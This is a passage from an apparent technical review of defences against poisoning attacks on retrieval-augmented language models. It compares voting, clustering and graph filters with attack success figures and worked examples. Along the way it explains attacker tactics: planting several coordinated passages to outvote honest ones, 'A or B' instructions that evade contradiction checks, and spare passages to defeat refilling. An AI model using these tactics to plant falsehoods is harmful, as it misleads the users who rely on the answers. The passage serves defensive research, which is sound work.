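With no defence, one passage with a denial did as well as five passages, but under the voting defence, five succeeded about twice as often as one. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough, because the two groups chose different questions and Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure of success.

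The denial's advantage over a plain false claim also disappeared under RobustRAG. Explaining why the other passages are wrong can work only if the model sees them together with the planted one. When the model answers from small groups, the planted passage influences only its own group. Much of the danger in an undefended system therefore comes from letting one passage discredit the rest, and a majority matters mainly once the system counts answers. However, an attacker who can plant five passages can win the count in a voting system.

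Planting several passages also protects the attacker against chance failures in retrieval. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Confundo* that published attacks weaken sharply when documents are cut into chunks, which can split the planted text, and that slightly rewording the question can halve their effect. Rewording lowered CorruptRAG's ASR on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%, however. Hu and colleagues also trained a model to write passages that withstand chunking and rewording, and it was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at changing factual answers.

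None of these studies tested several varied passages on a model as recent as GPT-5.5. That model gave the false answer about 40% of the time when a single passage stated it or denied the correct one. It is unknown whether adding four more passages in different styles would raise that figure. If it did, repetition would matter more for strong models than for small ones, which a single passage already misleads.

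## Defences that take a vote among passages

A voting defence limits how much each retrieved passage can influence the answer and chooses the answer with the most support, so a single planted passage cannot discredit all the others. However, the attacker can win if planted passages outnumber the honest ones that state the truth. Voting cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by about half or more in most tests when one retrieved passage is planted, but it gives no protection when three of five are planted.

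### Searching for more honest passages

The earliest of these defences widens the search. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a large collection usually states a fact in several places, and an attacker is unlikely to have altered all of them. For example, if someone falsifies Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page, the page about his mother, Ann Dunham, still gives the right one.

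For each question, GPT-3 wrote about ten new questions, worded as differently as possible, that should lead to the same answer. The system retrieved 100 passages for each new question, and the reader model answered the original question from each set. An answer passed a test called answer redundancy if it appeared in more than five of the 100 passages it came from. The system kept the answer from the original search if it passed. Otherwise, it took a majority vote among the answers from the new searches that passed.

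To test the method, Weller and colleagues took questions that the reader had answered correctly and replaced the right answer throughout the Wikipedia pages that the first search had found. With all of those pages falsified, the undefended reader answered 13.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and the defended one answered 33.2%. The largest gain on Natural Questions was 14 percentage points. The method also beat a plain majority vote among the new searches at every level of falsification.

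Wider searching helps only if other pages state the fact, and Weller and colleagues expect it to work less well for subjects that few pages mention. These subjects are data voids, where current chatbots most need help. An attacker can also easily reach the threshold by planting six passages with the same false answer, if the new searches retrieve them.

Whether they would is less certain. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, argue that rewording the question often fails against stronger attacks, because a good retriever matches a passage to many wordings of one question. The PoisonedRAG attack survived rewording in Zou and colleagues' test. But that test doesn't settle the matter, because Weller and colleagues' questions aim to reach different pages, not just to reword the original question.

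### Answering from each passage alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which keeps the passages apart while the reader answers. The version for short answers works as follows:

1. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups. By default it retrieves ten passages and puts one in each group.
2. The reader answers the question from each group separately, and replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
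3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within one answer does not raise its count.
4. The software discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
5. The reader answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

Counting keywords avoids treating "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, as ordinary voting would. The threshold for keeping a keyword is 3 answers or 20% of the number of groups that answered, whichever is smaller. If all ten groups answer, a keyword must appear in two answers, so a lone planted passage cannot get a new keyword through. If the system retrieves only five passages, the threshold falls to one and every keyword survives, so such a system would need a stricter setting.

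For longer answers, RobustRAG combines the groups' predictions one token at a time. The reader computes the probability of each possible next token from each group separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across groups. The token with the highest total comes next if its lead is large enough. Otherwise the system uses the token the reader would have chosen without any passages. No probability can exceed 1, so one planted passage can raise a token's total by at most 1.

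The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a simple vote. Suppose that the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker plants *k*′ of them. The planted passages push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked honest ones and leave the other *k* − *k*′ unchanged. Let *V*₁ be the number of these honest passages that support the leading answer, and *V*₂ the number that support the runner-up. No attacker can change the result if

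*V*₁ − *V*₂ > *k*′

The attacker's best strategy is to give all *k*′ votes to the runner-up, which would still be behind. This holds regardless of what the planted passages contain or where they rank, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

The condition applies to one question at a time, so Xiang and colleagues measured the share of test questions that RobustRAG is certain to answer correctly, which they call certifiable accuracy. With one planted passage in ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions about recent news, 31% to 38% on the same kind of question with short written answers, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. When half of the passages were planted, it fell to zero. An operator can't check the guarantee for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest.

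Real attacks did less damage than the worst case. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, with one PoisonedRAG passage always in the retrieved set, the attack succeeded 37% of the time without a defence and 12% of the time with keyword counting.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG depends on strong assumptions. Each good passage must answer the question by itself, the retriever must return many such passages, and the operator must run the model separately on each. The extra computation seems the least serious of these problems, since Xiang and colleagues measured response times between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as with no defence. They also acknowledge that questions requiring several passages are a problem, and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

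### Keeping the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the reader answer from each passage alone, but then uses the answers to choose which passages to keep. It discards passages that produce "I don't know" and compares the remaining answers in pairs using a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small network that labels two statements as agreeing, neutral or contradictory. If the model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a contradiction between two answers, the system links the passages that produced them.

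In the resulting graph, each link joins two passages that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages. The reader then answers from the chosen passages as usual. Finding the set takes milliseconds for 20 passages, since there are only about a million combinations to check.

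This approach preserves more information than keyword counting. Passages about different parts of a person's life do not contradict each other, so the system can keep them even if their answers share no keywords. With Llama 3.2 3B and no planted passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 out of 100 for writing biographies, and RobustRAG scored 56. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, also with no planted passages, ReliabilityRAG answered 60.0% correctly, RobustRAG 46.4% and the undefended system 56.2%.

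The two groups disagree about whether a defence should trust the ranking. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues consider it useful evidence, because search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to resist manipulation. Their argument is reasonable for web search, but it does not apply to a system that ranks passages only by their similarity to the question, because attackers write passages to maximise that similarity.

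ReliabilityRAG has two guarantees. The first is that, if the NLI model never errs, the system keeps exactly the honest passages whenever the attacker has planted fewer than half. The proof assumes that honest passages never contradict one another and that every planted passage contradicts every honest one. Any consistent set that includes a planted passage therefore contains no honest ones, so it is smaller than the set of all honest passages.

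The other guarantee allows for errors by the NLI model but requires that at most a fifth of the passages are planted. If the model's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows. With 20 passages, four of them planted, and one choice of the theorem's constants, the model's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between honest answers must be below 1.6%. The model may miss up to about 25% of the contradictions between honest and planted answers.

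These limits are hard to meet. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones, although those tests don't measure the same two errors. Their simulations were more encouraging. With ten relevant passages, false alarms in 5% of pairs, and missed contradictions in 20% or 40%, planted passages hardly ever entered the largest set unless there were more than about three.

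An attacker can also try to avoid being flagged by planting an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer, because the NLI model rarely treats "A or B" as a contradiction of A. At the top of a list of 50 passages, Shen and colleagues planted one with this instruction. It reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% when the instruction was to answer B. Accuracy did not fall, because the reader usually chose A when given both answers.

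For longer lists, the system draws small random samples that favour high-ranked passages. The reader answers from each sample, and the system checks the answers for contradictions. If planted passages hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². The guarantee for this version requires that more than half of the samples contain no planted passages, so η must be below about 29%. At η = 10%, 81% of samples contain none on average, and the chance that 20 samples fail the requirement is at most 2.1%.

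### Five passages with one, two or three planted

Suppose that the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1934 and the attacker wants the system to answer 1931. The retriever returns five passages, the reader answers from each one separately, and each planted passage replaces an honest one. The table gives the number of votes for 1934, then for 1931.

| What the honest passages state | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
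|---|---|---|---|
| All give 1934 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| One gives no date, the rest 1934 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| One wrongly gives 1931, the rest 1934 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Two give no date, the rest 1934 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |

If every honest passage gives the right date, the system withstands two planted passages, because the honest lead of three votes exceeds the attacker's two votes. The attacker wins in every row with three planted passages.

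With two planted passages, the result depends on the three honest ones. The vote is tied if one of them gives no date or a wrong date other than the planted one, such as 1943. The attacker wins if one gives the planted date or if two give no date. An attacker can therefore gain votes from honest sources by choosing a common misconception as the false answer.

ReliabilityRAG would break the tie by rank. In the earlier example, the two best planted passages scored 0.90 and 0.86, and the three best honest ones scored 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74. If the honest passage at 0.81 gives no date, the planted passages rank first and third, and the two useful honest ones rank second and fifth. The system would keep the planted pair because it includes the top-ranked passage.

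### Memory and internal representations

Astute RAG adds the model's own memory to the comparison. The model writes a text about the question from memory, then sorts this text and the retrieved passages into groups whose members agree. It works out an answer from each group and chooses the answer it rates most reliable. The attacker cannot edit the model's memory, so it is a useful independent source, but it helps only when it contains the answer. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15.5% of Li, Guo and Xu's questions correctly.

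Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for a majority in the numbers inside a neural network instead of in written answers. They run the question through a separate encoder, first alone and then with each passage, to measure how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. They keep the numbers that respond most, limit unusually large changes, and subtract the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. What remains should reflect what each passage claims.

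RAGSentinel then finds the centre of these changes with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. On a line with three points at 0 and two at 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4. If one more point moves to 10, the median becomes 10. The system scores each passage by its distance from this centre and from its nearest neighbours, discards those that are too far away, and passes at most half of the original set (rounded up) to the reader.

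Quan and colleagues compared these defences using ten retrieved passages per question, always including one planted by PoisonedRAG. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions from each dataset.

| Defence | Natural Questions, clean accuracy | Natural Questions, ASR | HotpotQA, clean accuracy | HotpotQA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% | 71% | 61% |
| RobustRAG | 63% | 18% | 55% | 34% |
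| Astute RAG | 70% | 15% | 68% | 23% |
| RAGSentinel | 63% | 6% | 69% | 11% |

All three defences helped against one planted passage. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate below 14% when up to two of ten passages were planted. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

RAGSentinel also has a certificate, a proof that it removes every planted passage and keeps only honest ones under certain assumptions:

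- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
- The honest passages' changes are close together, and their average does not vanish when the software subtracts the shared topic.
- Every planted passage's change points in a clearly different direction from every honest one's.

The theorem also requires the gap between planted and honest passages to be large compared with the differences among the honest ones. Planted passages shift the median, which makes this condition harder to meet. The proof multiplies the largest distance between two honest passages by *k*/(*k* − 2*k*′). For ten passages, this factor is 1.25 with one planted and 5 with four, so honest passages must agree much more closely as the planted share approaches half.

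RAGSentinel's certificate is weaker than RobustRAG's because it holds only if the encoder separates the planted text from the honest text, whereas RobustRAG's holds for any text the attacker might plant. Quan and colleagues do not claim that the encoder will always separate them. They tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the encoder, and the ASR rose only slightly. They leave open what an attacker with access to the encoder could do.

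### What happens as poison occupancy rises

Li, Guo and Xu tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG in the Natural Questions experiment described earlier and sorted the results by poison occupancy. The table compares these results with those they got for an undefended reader.

| Poison occupancy (of five) | ASR with no defence | ASR with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
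| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

Voting halved the attack success rate when one planted passage was retrieved, but made almost no difference with two and none with three. The comparison is approximate because only the undefended figures come from the test that used the same questions for each number of planted passages. In the voting figures, harder questions may account for part of the rise in attack success as the number of planted passages increases.

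Across all cases in which a planted passage was retrieved, the two defences lowered the ASR only from 57.6% to 51.2%. The drop was small because most of these cases were the worst kind, in which the retriever returned three planted passages. The reported rates imply that this happened in about 56% of cases, with two planted passages in 28% and one in 16%. The defences also cut clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, so the operator would lose about a third of the correct answers on ordinary questions.

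RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG gave identical answers on every question because they became the same method in this test. Li, Guo and Xu had the reader give a short answer from each passage and treated any two different answers as contradictory. The largest set of passages without contradictions is then the largest group with the same answer, which is also the group that wins a vote. The experiment therefore measures how well a simple vote works, and does not test RobustRAG's keyword counting or ReliabilityRAG's NLI model.

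The results do not contradict either guarantee. RobustRAG's guarantee covers only questions where the honest answer's lead is larger than the number of planted passages. ReliabilityRAG's more realistic guarantee allows at most one in five passages to be planted and applies only to larger sets of passages. Its stricter version allows two in five, but only if the honest passages are relevant and consistent and the NLI model makes no mistakes. Li, Guo and Xu point out that the guarantees depend on how many honest passages give a useful answer and whether those answers agree.

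Shen and colleagues retrieved results from Google for Natural Questions and found that on average only 31% of the passages for a question contained the correct answer word for word. The averages for two other question sets were 26% and 19%. At 31%, about one of three honest passages would state the answer, and two planted passages would outnumber it. The figure is a rough guide to Li, Guo and Xu's test, which used a different collection, and it misses answers that are worded differently. But it explains why two planted passages could do nearly as much damage as three.

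Shen and colleagues reported much better results against several planted passages, but under easier conditions. With four of the ten passages attacked, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of news questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. For that test, they had replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. The attacked passages were also ranked lowest, and contained instructions to the model instead of false evidence.

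Voting can do slightly worse than no defence when no single honest passage answers the question. In Li, Guo and Xu's test on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, attacks succeeded 75.1% of the time against RobustRAG and 73.5% of the time against the undefended system, counting only questions for which a planted passage was retrieved. This is probably because the reader cannot answer from half of the evidence, so honest passages produce no votes, while each planted passage states a complete answer.

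The defences did somewhat better when the planted passages had to compete with the full collection, because three planted passages reached the reader much less often. Among questions with a planted passage in the retrieved set, the ASR was 41.7% with voting and 51.3% without it. Using a newer reader, Qwen3.5-9B, made little difference in the original set-up, where the ASR was 47.7% with voting and 52.8% without it.

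Retrieving more passages could add honest votes, but a vote still counts planted passages with a common origin as separate witnesses.

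## Defences that treat close agreement as a warning

A vote among five passages fails once three of them are planted. Other defences look for the planted group itself, because passages unusually similar to one another and to the question may have one author. Li, Guo and Xu's CoordGuard cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 57.6% to 16.7% in their test with three planted passages. But with nothing planted, the system using CoordGuard answered only slightly more questions correctly than its reader could with no passages.

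### Why planted passages bunch together

In the bridge example, agreement between three passages raised the probability that they shared an origin. Dong and colleagues' method for detecting copiers needs many claims from each source, which are not available for a single question. But software can still compare the text of the passages.

An attacker who plants several passages for one question tends to make them alike. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, point out that PoisonedRAG writes every passage for a question with the same language model and instructions. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, add that the attacker has to move each passage's vector towards the question's vector to get the passage retrieved, so the vectors end up close together. Honest passages have different authors and purposes, and their vectors are usually more scattered.

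### Splitting the retrieved set in two

In its first stage, TrustRAG uses K-means clustering to sort the retrieved passages into two groups. The algorithm picks two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages and repeats until nothing changes. TrustRAG treats the tighter group as suspicious. It also checks word overlap and keeps a group whose members share few words. It measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

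In the second stage, the reader model writes a short text from memory, compares it with the passages left after the first stage and chooses which to rely on. Zhou and colleagues tested both stages with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages. The table gives the ASR over all attacked questions.

| Planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage | TrustRAG, both stages |
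|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

The first stage works well against two or three planted passages but poorly against one, which has no other planted passage to cluster with. Zhou and colleagues expected this and set up the word-overlap check so that the first stage would leave a single planted passage for the second stage.

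The second stage depends on how well the model can answer without the passages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these questions correctly that way, so its memory was a good independent check. In Li, Guo and Xu's test, where the reader could answer only 15.5% of the questions from memory, adding the second stage lowered the ASR from 31.3% to 27.0% but also lowered clean accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%.

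The clustering also removes honest passages even without an attack. The first stage discarded between 12% and 33% of them, depending on the question set and the encoder. Without the word-overlap check, it discarded about half, because K-means always produces two groups and one is always tighter.

### A graph that rewards resemblance

*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also compares passages, but it starts from the opposite assumption, that honest passages about a subject resemble one another while a planted passage resembles the question and little else. In its data, the average similarity was 0.82 between honest passages and 0.35 between planted and honest ones.

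The system retrieves ten passages and links each pair with a weight:

*w*ᵢⱼ = max(sim(*i*, *j*) − α[sim(*i*, *q*) + sim(*j*, *q*)], 0)

The term in square brackets penalises passages for being close to the question *q*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An algorithm based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, then gives every passage an equal score and repeatedly passes most of each score along the links between passages. This raises the scores of well-connected passages and lowers those of isolated ones. The reader receives the five passages with the highest scores.

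With GPT-3.5 Turbo and one planted passage, GRADA lowered the attack success rate from 55.7% to 3.0% on Natural Questions and from 59.0% to 10.0% on HotpotQA. It left clean accuracy about the same on Natural Questions but cut it from 64.3% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, where the facts for one answer come from articles that may have little in common.

Zheng and colleagues planted one passage because PoisonedRAG's usual five formed an obvious cluster, which they thought software could merge. They acknowledge that GRADA works less well when planted passages are in the majority. Several planted passages could raise one another's scores, just as genuine ones do. In Li, Guo and Xu's re-run with three planted passages, the ASR was 24.5% when closeness to the question had no weight and 35.2% when it had full weight. Their version rewarded that closeness, whereas Zheng and colleagues' best version penalises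 it, so the re-run may understate GRADA's effectiveness.

### Which cluster to keep

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, tried to avoid deleting honest clusters by requiring two signs of trouble. The first is that a passage lies very close to the centre of its cluster. For the second, a language model extracts the people, things and relations that a passage mentions and compares them with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. The filter removes a passage only if it is both tightly clustered and unlike the checked documents. (One of the paper's equations has the first comparison the wrong way round, but the text and the algorithm agree on this.)

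The second sign may reflect the model's own judgement of truth. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the checked document concerns a French aeroplane that disappeared in 1927, and the two passages being scored concern the song "Can't Help Falling in Love". The model rated neither passage as similar to the checked document. It gave a low risk score to the passage crediting Elvis Presley and a high one to the passage crediting Frank Sinatra, which it labelled a false claim. A model could do that only for facts it had learned in training.

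Like TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG later has the reader check the remaining passages against one another and against its memory. In a test on HotpotQA with Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, in which every retrieved passage was planted, the full system had an ASR of 8%. Removing the first filter, with both of its tests, raised the ASR to 25%, and removing the later check raised it to 56%.

Li, Guo and Xu also tested a filter they call SeCon-RAG, but their version divides the passages into two clusters and keeps the more coherent one, which reverses the published rule. Three passages written to support one claim are often more alike than two honest passages from different pages, and the system then keeps the planted group and deletes the evidence against it. The attack success rate was 40.7%, the highest of the filters in that comparison. This is evidence against keeping the more coherent cluster,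 but it is little evidence about SeCon-RAG as its designers describe it.

### Comparing rankings

BiRD looks for the same bunching in the order of search results. It first retrieves 20 passages for the question. Then it uses each passage as a query, retrieves another list, and measures how closely the two lists agree on the order of the passages they share. The measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If *r* is a passage's similarity to the question and *c* is the correlation, the passage's risk score is

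*r* / (1 − *c*)

and the system removes every passage that scores above 2.5. With an invented similarity of 0.8, a correlation of 0.9 gives a score of 8 and a correlation of 0.2 gives a score of 1. A planted passage tends to score high because it sits near the question and the other planted passages, so a search from its position finds much the same list.

BiRD lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 16% against five PoisonedRAG passages, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 62%. Gao and colleagues suggest using known attacks to choose the threshold, which would then depend on the attacks the operator already has.

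### How CoordGuard works

CoordGuard examines the vectors of the retrieved passages before the reader sees them. It doesn't need examples of planted passages, and it never consults the reader's memory. Li, Guo and Xu describe a procedure that amounts to six steps:

1. An encoder turns the question and the passages into vectors. Let *s*ᵢ be the similarity of passage *i* to the question and *S*ᵢⱼ the similarity of passages *i* and *j*.
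2. The software weights each pair by the closeness to the question of its less relevant member: *W*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ × min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ). Two passages that resemble each other but have little to do with the question therefore get a low value.
3. It rescales these values, because some questions attract more similar passages than others: *Z*ᵢⱼ = (*W*ᵢⱼ − median) / (MAD + ε). The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a value from the median, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
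4. It links every pair whose *Z* is above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through others, form a group. If there are no links, the reader gets all the passages.
5. It scores each group *C* as Φ(*C*) = *D* × *R* × ln(1 + |*C*|), where *D* is the average similarity between members, *R* is their average closeness to the question and |*C*| is their number.
6. It takes the group with the highest score and removes it, either always or only if the score exceeds a threshold.

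To set the threshold, the operator runs the system on questions with honest passages and records the highest group score for each question. A threshold at the 80th percentile of these scores would make the filter act on about a fifth of ordinary questions. The operator must be confident that the sample is honest, and the threshold is valid only for the encoder and retriever used to set it.

### Five passages, with invented similarities

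In the bridge example, the three planted passages (P1, P2 and P3) score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.85 against the question, and the two honest ones (H1 and H2) score 0.88 and 0.81. The similarities between passages in the table below are invented, and the other columns are calculated with the formulas.

| Pair | Similarity *S* | Weighted *W* | Rescaled *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 0.92 | 0.791 | 1.96 |
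| P2, P3 | 0.91 | 0.774 | 1.72 |
| P1, P3 | 0.90 | 0.765 | 1.60 |
| P1, H1 | 0.78 | 0.686 | 0.55 |
| P2, H1 | 0.76 | 0.654 | 0.11 |
| P3, H1 | 0.75 | 0.638 | −0.11 |
| H1, H2 | 0.74 | 0.599 | −0.62 |
| P3, H2 | 0.71 | 0.575 | −0.95 |
| P1, H2 | 0.70 | 0.567 | −1.05 |
| P2, H2 | 0.69 | 0.559 | −1.16 |

For the first pair, *W* is 0.92 × 0.86 = 0.791. The median of the ten weighted values is 0.646 and the MAD is 0.0745, so *Z* is (0.791 − 0.646)/0.0745, or about 1.96. Only the three planted pairs have a *Z* above 1, so the group contains only the planted passages. Its score is 0.91 × 0.87 × ln 4 = 1.10. If the system removes the group, the reader receives only H1 and H2.

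The rescaling can also produce a group when all the passages are honest, which this example does not show. Step 3 compares each pair with the other pairs for the same question, so a group forms whenever some pairs stand out from the rest. With five passages there are ten pairs. Unless there are ties, five pairs lie above the median, and five lie further from it than the MAD. A group fails to form only if the five pairs above the median are also the five nearest to it. That is rare, and in Li, Guo and Xu's tests the version that always removes a group removed passages for 90% of honest questions, almost as often as for attacked ones (92%). It removed about half the passages on average.

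### Results

Li, Guo and Xu compared the defences in the same Natural Questions test they used for the voting methods. CoordGuard can use Contriever, which is also the retriever, or e5 as its encoder. The ASR counts only questions for which the retriever returned a planted passage.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Voting (RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG) | 21.6% | 51.2% |
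| TrustRAG, first stage | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| BiRD | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removes, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, always removes, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard, threshold at 80th percentile, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| No passages at all | 15.5% | not applicable |

With e5, always removing a group gives the lowest ASR but nearly the lowest clean accuracy. Retrieval raises the reader's accuracy by 17.3 points, from 15.5% to 32.8%, and the filter loses 13.6 of those points, most of the benefit of retrieval.

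The threshold version is easier to justify because it prevented over two fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A lower threshold gave 30.2% clean accuracy and an ASR of 26.7%, slightly better than TrustRAG's first stage on both measures. BiRD almost matched CoordGuard when both filtered heavily, but its ASR rose to 47.9% when the researchers adjusted it to keep clean accuracy near 30%.

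Deleting passages could lower the ASR just by giving the attacker fewer chances, so Li, Guo and Xu compared CoordGuard with rules that removed the same number of passages for each question. Random removal left an ASR of 46.9%, and removing the passages furthest from the question left 57.1%. Removing the group CoordGuard chose left 13.8% on these questions. Removing the largest group, or the one closest to the question, worked about as well (14.4% and 12.8%). Most of the reduction evidently comes from how CoordGuard forms groups, and the exact score it uses to choose which group to remove matters little.

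The ASR also fell in other settings. Always removing a group lowered it from 52.8% to 14.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, and by the same amount in a single run with Qwen3.5-9B. On HotpotQA it fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, while clean accuracy dropped by only 1.6 points. When the planted passages competed with the full collection, it fell from 51.3% to 17.8%.

### A planted passage with no partner

CoordGuard ignores single passages, so an attacker who plants only one might evade it. Li, Guo and Xu tested this by varying only the number of planted passages. Always removing a group left an attack success rate of 6.7% with two planted passages and 8.1% with three, but 21.3% with one. That last rate is about the same as the 22.8% for voting in a less controlled comparison.

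They explain the higher figure by saying that a lone planted passage joins no group. That explanation must be incomplete, because the undefended ASR with one planted passage was 48.4%, and the filter would be unlikely to halve it if it usually left the passage in place. The lone passage probably often joins a group of honest passages on the same subject and is removed with them.

Suppose that, in the invented example, P1, H1 and H2 stay but honest passages replace the other two planted ones. The new passages score 0.74 and 0.70 against the question, describe the bridge without dating it, and have similarities of 0.62 to 0.70 with the other passages. The three passages closest to the question now link together, although their similarities to one another are only 0.70 to 0.78. Their group scores 0.74 × 0.86 × ln 4 = 0.89.

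If the system always removes a group, it deletes the false date along with the passages that give the true one, leaving the reader with no date. If the threshold is 1.0, the group falls below it and the planted passage reaches the reader with its neighbours. If H1 and H2 had closely resembled each other and P1 had resembled neither, the filter would have deleted the two honest passages and kept the false one. One-passage attacks such as CorruptRAG and DenialRAG already work against an undefended reader, so a threshold that depends on group size and similarity leaves a serious gap.

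### Benign agreement

CoordGuard loses clean accuracy mainly because of benign agreement, in which honest passages resemble and support one another because they describe the same fact. Li, Guo and Xu examined the clean Natural Questions queries on which filtering lowered accuracy. In 80% of them, the answer had only one source of support, and the filter removed the group of passages from that source. Near-identical passages accounted for only 1% of these cases, so deleting duplicates first would not have avoided the problem.

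Sometimes the answer to a question appears only in one encyclopedia article, which the software has cut into several passages. These passages share a subject, vocabulary and author, and they are the closest in the collection to the question. Because they have a common origin, they count as one source, but that source may well be right. In the earlier calculation, three copies of an honest source were still right 70% of the time. Removing the group discards the source instead of counting it once.

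Li, Guo and Xu tried counting each removed group once by keeping only its most central passage. Clean accuracy recovered to 27.7%, but the ASR rose to 48.8%, almost exactly the same as with one planted passage and an undefended reader. Counting each group once is therefore not enough when few honest passages state the answer, because a single false passage can still mislead the reader.

The group score separates attacked questions from honest ones only moderately well. Li, Guo and Xu measured how often a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The result was between 66% and 74% across seven encoders, where 50% would be no better than chance. Because the scores overlap, the operator must either let some attacks through or delete some good evidence.

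An operator can at least control how often the filter interferes with honest questions. Suppose 500 honest questions have been scored and a new question's highest group score is *A*. The operator calculates

*p* = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as *A*) / 501

and removes the group if *p* is at most 0.10. In the tests this rule acted on 10% of honest questions and 51% of attacked ones, with 30.8% clean accuracy and an ASR of 32.5%. The guarantee concerns honest questions that resemble the sample. It says nothing about how many attacks the filter will catch, and a collection full of single-source subjects would need its own sample.

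Retrieving more passages should add honest evidence, but it doesn't avoid the loss of clean accuracy. With 20 passages per question, every question produced a group, and the filter removed 15.8 of the 20 passages on average. The ASR fell to 10.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%, a loss of about two fifths, as with five passages.

### What remains after removal

A lower ASR doesn't mean that the reader now answers correctly. Li, Guo and Xu followed 1,945 cases in which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer, and recorded what happened when CoordGuard always removed a group. They also tried replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones from a keyword search, chosen either for closeness to the question or at random.

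| Reader's reply | Group removed | Refilled with closest passages | Refilled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 21.0% | 40.2% | 23.7% |
| Attacker's answer | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| A third, wrong answer | 60.8% | 50.1% | 60.2% |
| No answer | 6.0% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

After removal, the most common result was a wrong answer that nobody had planted. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count these answers because they don't contain the attacker's planted falsehood, but the user still gets a wrong answer. The reader model rarely declined to answer, perhaps because it was instructed to give only a short answer.

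Refilling with the closest passages nearly doubled the share of correct answers. It also raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9% on honest questions where the filter had removed a good group, compared with 21.9% for the undefended system on the same questions. The extra passages probably brought in evidence that had not made the original top five.

The set-up made refilling safer than it would be in practice, because the planted passages were in a short list of candidates but not in the lower ranks of the collection. When Li, Guo and Xu added them to the full collection, refilling still gave 40.3% correct answers. But when they forced passages from the removed group back into the refill, the attacker's answer returned in 75.9% of cases. An attacker who expects refilling could plant spare passages for use after the first group is removed. A search that avoided passages resembling the removed group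 cut the attack success rate in the forced case to 9.7%. In ordinary cases, however, it recovered no more correct answers than random refilling, because the genuine evidence lay in the same region as the planted text.

### Attackers who adapt

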